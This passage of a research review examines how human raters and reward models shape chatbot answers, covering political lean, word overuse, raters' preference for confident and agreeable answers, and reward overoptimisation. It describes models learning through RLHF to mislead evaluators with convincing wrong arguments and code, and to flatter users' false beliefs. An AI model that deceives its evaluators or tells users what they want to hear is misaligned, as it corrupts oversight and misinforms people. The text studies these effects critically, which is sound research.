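Raters' opinions should be easier to find in reward models, because these learn directly from preference data. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three open reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Larger models favored them more, though these also differed in their training data.

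They then repeated the test without raters' opinions. They trained 12 new reward models, one for each combination of four datasets and three sizes of the open model Pythia, to score true statements above false ones. The datasets included school science and basic facts, and the researchers removed the few items with political content. Even so, 11 of the 12 scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

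This is some of the stronger evidence against explaining the lean simply by raters' politics, since nobody had chosen the better answers by taste. Fulay and colleagues couldn't find the cause. Word patterns shared by true and left-leaning statements seemed to explain the result for only one of the four datasets. The models may have learned to associate truth with left-wing positions during pre-training, and GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for one side. The lean also varied by topic, and on taxes the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements.

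*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used a different test, the OpinionQA questions, and got a different result. It tested seven open reward models, including UltraRM and one from the OpenAssistant project, both of which appear to be among the three that Fulay and colleagues tested. The models best matched the views of people from the American South with less formal education. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

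These results can both be correct, because the tests were different. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two opposed statements gets the higher score, whereas Elle turned the scores into probabilities and compared them with a group's full range of answers. With Elle's method, a reward model whose scores differ only slightly would seem to have evenly spread opinions, and would match any group whose members disagree a lot. The choice of test can therefore easily change whose opinions a model seems to have. Comparing opposed statements is probably the better guide to which way training would push a chatbot.

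Developers can also change a reward model by telling raters what to look for. In Anthropic's 2022 data, raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on both. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%.

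This experiment changed the preference data and kept the training method the same. The effect was large, but it came from differences in the raters' instructions and the conversations they saw, not from their politics. Similarly, if a developer tells raters to reject answers that demean immigrants, or trains the chatbot to refuse requests for such answers, the chatbot might give more liberal answers to survey questions about immigration, even if every rater is conservative.

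A developer could measure how much raters' own views matter by having two pools of raters with different views judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions, then training a copy of the same model on each pool's choices. None of these studies of political lean did this. Raters probably contribute to the lean of some chatbots, because reward models learn from their choices and training magnifies small majorities. But we can't tell from the evidence how much they contribute, and part of the lean would probably remain even if the raters were politically balanced.

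### Do raters explain why chatbots say "delve"?

Word choice is easier to test than politics because researchers can count words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. These words also became much more common in scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. A popular explanation for ChatGPT's overuse of them is that the raters came from countries such as Nigeria, where these words might be more common in formal English.

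Juzek and Ward found no support for this idea in a collection of texts from different English-speaking countries. But most of its national samples contain only about a million words, which is small for studying rare words, so they couldn't rule the idea out. They also found the words were much less common in news, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which makes pre-training text an unlikely source.

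Post-training seemed a more likely cause. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable abstracts were to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Abstracts by ChatGPT and by people were about equally predictable to the version with only pre-training, but ChatGPT's were much more predictable to the finished chatbot. However, the chatbot's post-training included imitation of example answers as well as RLHF, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. An experiment with human participants was inconclusive. They seemed to have become wary of "delve" itself, perhaps because they had learned to associate it with AI.

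For a second experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue almost 10,000 scientific abstracts. The finished chatbot used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the version with only pre-training. (The increase of over 8,000% sounds very precise, but 0.6 per million means the earlier version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words.)

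They then made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. In each pair, one abstract had many of the words that the chatbot had started to use more, and the other had few. They left out the most notorious words, such as "delve". To imitate a typical rater pool, they recruited 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, and asked which abstract they preferred. After removing inattentive and very fast participants, they had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

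Juzek and Ward call this a highly significant preference, but their main test treats the choices as independent, although each remaining participant made about 19 of them. They also fitted a model that allowed for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts, but the significance test they report for it compares the share of votes for the word-heavy abstract with zero instead of 50%. From their figures, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 49.3% to 55.5%, so an even split is still possible.

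If the true share is 52.4%, training could amplify this slight preference. At β = 0.1, a chatbot that started out writing both kinds of abstract equally often would write the word-heavy kind 72% of the time. That increase is much smaller than the rise in "nuanced", and participants chose abstracts containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time. They might have liked the word before they began to associate it with chatbots.

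Even a clear preference wouldn't have shown that the raters' countries were responsible, because the study had no comparison group from a country such as Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward suggest that the participants' age or the task itself could matter. Someone judging an unfamiliar abstract quickly may take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. If so, people from anywhere would make the same choice, and recruiting raters from other countries wouldn't help.

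Chatbots also overuse certain words in languages other than English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared text by GPT-4.1 with news articles by people. In English, "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the model's text and 16 times in the human text. A verb with a similar meaning was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, according to a summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). The dialect of English that raters speak can't directly explain overuse in other languages, but the Korean study points out that a preference learned from mostly English post-training data could carry over through translation of the favourite English words.

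### What happens when people like both answers?

Even if a pool of raters has no clear favourite, the reward model has to score each answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using open-ended prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people choose between the answers in each of 500 pairs. With so many judgements of each item, they could separate answers that people found equally good from answers that divided them.

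Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models and four AI judges. The scores followed human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. They worry that a reward model will score one answer well above another that people like just as much, and that training will then favour the higher-scoring answer. At β = 0.1, a mistaken score gap of only 0.2 would make one answer about seven times as common as the other.

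Part of this result is expected, because selecting answers with nearly the same average rating leaves little variation to predict, so the correlation falls for any imperfect judge. The problem is still just as real for a chatbot, since the training optimum depends on the score gaps whether or not those gaps are meaningful.

Chatbots give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and most of the 1,250 answers were variations on time as a river, with a smaller group about time as a weaver. Across 100 prompts, a single model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers did not establish the cause, but mentioned pre-training text, post-training and training on other chatbots' answers as possibilities.

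*The One-Word Census* (2026) suggests that training a model to imitate example answers may narrow its answers more than ratings do. It compared the one-word answers of 105 models and followed a few open models through their training. After pre-training, the answers of OLMo 3.1 32B were about as varied as a random choice among 59 equally likely words. That number fell to between five and six after supervised fine-tuning, and to between four and five after DPO and reinforcement learning. Some of the first drop came from the model learning to answer the question at all, but most of the narrowing happened before any training on preference data.

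## Do raters prefer confident answers, even wrong ones?

Raters can quickly tell whether an answer is fluent and sounds confident, but they have to look things up to find out whether it is true. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. One answer confidently gives the wrong year, and the other reads, "I'm not sure, but probably the early 1930s." A rater who doesn't check may well prefer the first because it looks more useful. If most raters judge this way, they share the same error, and adding more raters won't stop confident mistakes from winning comparisons.

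Raters often have little time to check answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, paid crowd raters £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors. Median pay across their experiments was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater probably spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, raters had to read the prompt and both answers, look for seven kinds of error in each, and use Wikipedia or Google to check the facts.

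### What lowers an answer's score

Hosking and colleagues first studied which mistakes matter to raters. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of raters scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

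Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and changes to or misrepresentations of information from the prompt lowered it much less. This is partly reasonable, because a refusal gives the user nothing, while a how-to guide with one wrong detail may still be useful. The raters who gave the scores may also not have noticed the factual errors.

The estimate also depends on the second group's marks, and those raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If many of the marks for factual errors are wrong, real errors will seem to matter less than they do.

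To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored it lower than the answer beside it over 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these misplaced answers, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have made them suspect other faults, and a good one could just as well make raters overlook them.

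### Errors in assertive answers

For their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues added instructions to some of the prompts. One told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Raters saw only the original prompt and the answers.

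This gave 1,500 answers from five models. Separate groups of crowd raters scored their quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers also checked about 300 of the answers for errors themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two sets of people marked these shares of answers as containing a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Researchers |
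|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd raters thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. Crowd raters also marked fewer assertive answers than cautious ones as misrepresenting the prompt (2.6% and 8.5%), while the researchers marked more (19.3% and 14.6%). Complex language had no such effect on the crowd raters, who found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

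The cautious answers may really have contained fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. But the researchers' samples are small. Their percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap between the crowd and the researchers grew from about 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. Chance is less likely to explain that increase, but these samples can't rule it out with much confidence.

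Another weakness is that the researchers did the expert check themselves. They knew what they expected to find, and they could usually have told from an answer's tone which instruction the model had received. They acknowledged that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. If they searched assertive answers more thoroughly for errors, they would have exaggerated the effect. But they didn't influence the crowd's own count, which fell from 7.1% to 2.2%. Unless telling a model to sound like an expert made it much more accurate, the crowd raters were probably missing errors because of the tone.

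Adding raters and taking a majority vote wouldn't catch mistakes that most raters miss. A developer who wants to find factual errors would do better to investigate any mistake that even one rater reports.

Hosking and colleagues also found that assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. For complexity and quality, it was 0.53. Better answers may simply sound more assertive, so the first correlation doesn't establish that raters reward assertiveness. This explanation is more likely because raters scored assertiveness by judging how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a rater who thinks an answer is good will naturally call it persuasive.

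The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin. With the assertive instruction, the same model gave a recipe for sloe gin. Raters would prefer the recipe whatever they thought of confident language. Across all the models, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

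### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four existing preference datasets for hedges, such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm 100% certain", to see whether raters reward confidence in ordinary comparisons. An answer with neither is a plain statement. One of the datasets was from Anthropic and two were from OpenAI. The fourth has "synthetic" in its title, so it may not record any human choices.

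Raters did not favour emphatic answers. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the answers that raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. If there were equal numbers of chosen and rejected answers, raters chose about 48% of emphatic answers and 47% of hedged ones, both slightly below the 50% average.

In the direct comparisons Zhou and colleagues looked at, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. The bias is small. The researchers also didn't check which answers were correct, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse.

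The researchers also tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on these four datasets. They paired questions about capital cities with responses built from common phrases such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

These gaps are far larger than the human data suggest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 means about 99.7% of raters would choose the plain statement over the hedged one. This may be partly because only the wording varied in this test, whereas real answers differ in many other ways. Short phrases about capital cities may also be unlike most of the reward model's training data, which would make its scores less reliable. The test also used only one reward model, and others might penalise hedges less.

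Despite their different methods, both studies suggest that sounding unsure lowers an answer's ratings more than sounding especially sure raises them. In Hosking and colleagues' study, cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, and assertive ones scored only slightly higher than those written with no added instruction. A chatbot can therefore benefit from stating its guesses plainly, even if it never adds a phrase like "without a doubt".

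People seem to read plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 Americans difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm sure it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it 89% of the time when the opening was emphatic and 86% when it was plain, but about 10% when it was hedged. Milder wording fell in between, with "I believe it's" at 64%.

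### Does a hedged answer deserve a lower score?

Looking up a hedged answer is sensible and doesn't mean the user thinks the answer is bad. If a chatbot doesn't know the capital of Palau, a user is better off with a warning than a confident guess. In another part of the experiment, Zhou and colleagues had participants answer 50 questions with help from an AI that was emphatic when right and hedged when wrong. Participants learned the pattern quickly and made the right decision 97% of the time. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so participants could not have done nearly so well without the hedges.

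For another group, the AI was emphatically wrong five times in the first 20 questions. Its wording was accurate for the remaining 30, but these participants made the right decision on only 86% of the questions where its wording was accurate. Each group had only 25 people. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring 20% to exclude careless participants, so typical users might do worse.

Real chatbots don't hedge so reliably. In a test of language models' answers, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. A rater who can't check the facts therefore has some reason to prefer an unhedged answer, but only a weak one, because 75.3% of the wrong answers were also unhedged. If raters saw one right and one wrong answer, chose the more confident-sounding one, and guessed when the two sounded equally sure, they would be correct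 about 56% of the time.

That figure compares answers to different questions, and models may hedge more on hard questions. The advantage could be smaller when a rater compares two answers to the same question, as in RLHF.

A rater who knew the facts could rank a correct unhedged answer first, then a correct hedged one, then a wrong hedged one, and a wrong unhedged one last. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes this order as a test for reward models, and every model it tested significantly preferred wrong unhedged answers to wrong hedged ones. Both answers in that comparison were wrong, so the preference can't be justified by hedged answers being wrong more often. The models' accuracy in identifying correct answers also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

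Language models that judge answers in place of people seem to have a similar bias. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven of them score hedged and confident versions of job interview answers. All seven scored the confident versions higher on average, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. In one example, the hedged version said that programmers use Big-O notation to analyse "mainly" the worst case, while the confident version left out "mainly", which made it less accurate. However, an interviewer might reasonably want a candidate to sound confident, so the judges could penalise hedging less in answers to ordinary questions.

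These newer results suggest that switching to AI feedback won't automatically remove the penalty for hedging, but they are weaker evidence about human raters. Hosking and colleagues' raters read answers from 2023 models, and today's chatbots probably make fewer obvious mistakes. Raters might now miss an even larger share of the remaining errors because those are harder to find, but only a new experiment with human raters could test this.

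### How instructions change what raters reward

A developer's instructions can change what raters prioritise. When OpenAI was collecting training data for InstructGPT, it asked raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model was therefore trained on ratings from people told to favour a helpful answer even if it was somewhat less accurate. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks.

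InstructGPT still made things up less often than GPT-3, so putting helpfulness first didn't destroy its accuracy. It isn't clear how much more accurate it would have been with truthfulness first. The two aims often coincide, since a wrong answer is rarely much help, but whichever comes first, raters can only penalize errors they notice.

Even under the stricter rules, OpenAI told raters to prefer a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was something like medicine or law. It also warned them that hedging can mislead. For example, if a prompt asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer had to reject the premise, because replying that the reason was "not totally clear" would wrongly imply that she had been jailed.

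OpenAI also instructed its raters to reward humility about the model's knowledge, which may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it sometimes answered a simple question by saying there was no single answer and listing several possibilities, even when one was clearly right. They suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned this preference. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, instructions can easily reverse raters' dislike of hedges.

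It is harder to get raters to reward hedges only when the answer warrants them. A rater who doesn't know whether an answer is correct can't tell a sensible warning from needless doubt, so if they are told to reward humility, they can only do so by favouring cautious wording in general.

Asking raters to look for particular errors may help. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, some raters marked errors from a list of error types and also gave each answer an overall score. For almost every type, their scores were more closely related to the errors than were the scores of raters who hadn't seen the list. Some of this difference may only be due to raters trying to be consistent with the errors they had just marked. Looking for errors also doesn't help with mistakes that a rater never finds.

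### Do raters choose answers that agree with the user?

Another way for a wrong answer to please people is to agree with them. Researchers use the word sycophancy for telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. To find out whether raters encourage it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted this formula:

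P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_1φ_1 + … + α_23φ_23)))

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α_i measures how strongly raters favour that feature. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the score gap divided into 23 parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. Suppose each raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. If answer A is more truthful and answer B agrees more with the user, the two effects cancel and each answer has an even chance.

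Sharma and colleagues also compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. People and reward models usually rated the correction higher, but they sometimes gave the higher rating to a persuasive answer that supported the mistake.

Sharma and colleagues had the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 pick the best of several answers, then repeated the test after adding a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The answers it picked the second time were more truthful, so the model could evidently detect some of the false answers that it normally scored highly.

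But agreeing with a user isn't always a mistake, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a larger study of three datasets. Anthropic's data came from crowd raters, Chatbot Arena's from users voting on an open website, and Community Alignment's from raters in five countries. A language model scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit approval, and judged whether the user's claim was valid.

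The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other. The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference for valid factual claims | Difference for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
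| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Without these ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple claim that human ratings teach chatbots to flatter people.

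Chatbot Arena is a notable exception. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. For example, a user might claim that reading a partner's private messages is fine, then prefer an answer that approves over one that objects. Voters on the site judge answers to their own prompts, so they may dislike being corrected more than a paid rater would dislike seeing a stranger corrected. The figure is uncertain because Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported results for any group of more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100 the margin of error would be about 14 points.

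The preference for agreeable answers was stronger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but weaker in Anthropic's data (2.9 versus 12.5). The raters, their instructions, the prompts and the chatbots all varied between datasets, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. The language model's scores also contain mistakes, although its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test cases. Scores from two other language models showed a preference for agreeable answers in each dataset, again smallest in Community Alignment.

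### Length and formatting

Raters also see an answer's length immediately. In Hosking and colleagues' data, raters gave longer answers higher scores, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. This may not be a bias, because a longer answer can include a step or an explanation that the user needs. To separate length from content, researchers would have to compare answers that give the same information in more or fewer words.

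Hosking and colleagues also describe a study of programming questions by Kabir and others, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and others attributed this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. People still preferred the human answers in most cases, so style didn't generally outweigh correctness. But 39% is a lot given that error rate, and programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works, which isn't possible with a long, friendly answer about history.

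Instructions can counter raters' preference for long answers. OpenAI told raters in its guide for InstructGPT's final evaluation that a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling and doesn't repeat information from the question. Raters can follow that rule without knowing anything about the subject, so it is much easier to apply than a rule about truth.

The evidence on formatting is weaker. Bulleted lists and headings can make an answer look organised before anyone reads it, but formatting explained little of the variation in PRISM's scores. PRISM's short answers had little room for headings or lists, so formatting could matter more in the long answers chatbots usually give.

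## Does training on ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

Raters miss many errors in confident answers and somewhat prefer answers that agree with the user. During training, a chatbot produces many thousands of answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. If some false answers score well because they sound right, the chatbot may learn to write more of them.

### How a small error in the reward model grows

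In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers perfectly but gives the highest score to the other 1%, which are confident fabrications. A chatbot that writes only one answer will give a fabrication 1% of the time. If it writes ten, this rises to about 10%, and with 100 it rises to about 63%. The reward model hasn't changed, but each extra answer is another chance to produce a fabrication that it will score highest.

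Suppose the real quality of ordinary answers has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fabrication has a quality of −2. With ten candidates, the average quality of the answer kept is about 1.2, because usually all ten are ordinary answers and the reward model picks the best. With 100 candidates, the average is about −0.35, which is worse than taking the first answer. This is reward overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to predict has started to fall.

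Random errors in the scores are less dangerous. If quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 above average, and half of that will be real quality. The developer gets less improvement than the score indicates, but choosing among more answers still helps. Quality falls only if the reward model makes larger errors on some unusual kind of answer, as it does with the fabrication.

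Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Comparisons from people would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the raters. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised a chatbot against the small models and checked what the large one thought of the results. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the formula

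true score = d · (α − γd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting version, and α and γ are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score starts at zero, peaks when d reaches α/2γ, and is back at zero when d reaches α/γ. Under reinforcement learning the formula has γ ln d in place of γd.

More comparisons gave better results and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000, the small reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting version, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. DPO also has this problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula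 for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The benefit of collecting more comparisons grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate that the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise that gain by about 40%, and only if the developer also let the chatbot move further from its starting version. The formula fitted the results of their simulations well, though these used a model with 70 billion parameters in place of the raters.

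In all these experiments, the judge that stood in for people was right by definition. Real raters can be wrong, so training a chatbot on their ratings can fail in two ways. The chatbot may learn to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, such as nonsense, which the developer will notice as soon as people try it. It may also learn to give false answers that people like, and a test with human raters will then show an improvement.

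### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answer.

In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators on Upwork, all native English speakers and most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The evaluators had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which option was right. In the second task, another small model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience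 had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena or a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they used an automatic reward. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest. This was similar to how the evaluators checked programs, which was mostly with two or three simple tests. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

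After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct:

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

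The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares answers to the same questions. Each set-up had about 100 such questions. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 points, so the increases are probably real but their size is uncertain.

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. Approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6. If correctness didn't change, the evaluators accepted more wrong answers, an increase equal to about 11% of all answers, and rejected more right ones, an increase of about 5%. So in this set-up the training also made right answers harder to recognise. In the other two set-ups, nearly all the extra errors came from accepting wrong answers.

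The evaluators' explanations of their verdicts give some idea of what had changed. Before training, the model's false arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the model kept to a single position in each argument, and the evidence it invented or picked selectively seemed to support that position. Its wrong programs became more complicated and harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs now passed more often. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first.

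Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540), so a drop in effort doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so the effect wasn't limited to a few people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for true correctness. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

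### How realistic was the training?

A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so nobody could finish it in three. Even before the training, the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time. With an hour per question, they would surely have caught more errors. But many raters work under similar pressure, and Hosking and colleagues' raters probably had less than three minutes per pair. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to hurried rating, but a poor one to what careful experts would accept. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so we don't know how quickly the effect shrinks with more time or skill.

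The training itself is a bigger problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged some 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. So the chatbot usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the chatbot learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argue for it.

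They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the chatbot reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference.

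*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never explained this. (An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it leaves the passage out of the chatbot's inputs too, so a reader could hardly have guessed.)

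The reply has some merit, because a rater who never looks anything up is much like a reward model without the passage. But raters usually know something about the subject or check some of the answers. If they rate correct answers even modestly higher as a result, that could change what a chatbot learns, provided it has the information to answer correctly. The original question-answering experiment is therefore good evidence about the extreme case in which neither the chatbot nor its judge can find the right answer, but weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

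Chandna and colleagues didn't have people judge the improved chatbot's answers, so nobody knows whether the 28% that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also re-ran only one of the three set-ups. In the programming set-up, the code cut off about a third of the problems, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if flaws like this explained most of the effect. That makes the programming result the stronger one, although it came from only ten evaluators and an automatic reward. Chandna and colleagues accept the general idea that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

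### When training makes a chatbot agree with mistakes

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a chatbot more likely to accept a user's false belief. Suppose the starting version agrees with the belief with probability p and corrects it otherwise. With training at its mathematical optimum,

change in p = p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

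where m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m_correct is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common whenever m_agree is the larger of the two. When training is gentle (a large β), this comes down to which kind of answer has the higher average score.

When training is strong, a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome, because the exponential gives high scores so much weight. For example, suppose the starting version agrees half the time and every correction scores 0. Of the agreeing answers, 95% are clumsy and score −0.5, while 5% are persuasive and score 0.5. Agreeing answers score worse on average, so a developer who compared only average scores would expect training to reduce agreement. At β = 1 it does, from 50% to 40%. With stronger training, at β = 0.1, agreement instead rises to 88%,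 and nearly all of the agreeing answers are persuasive.

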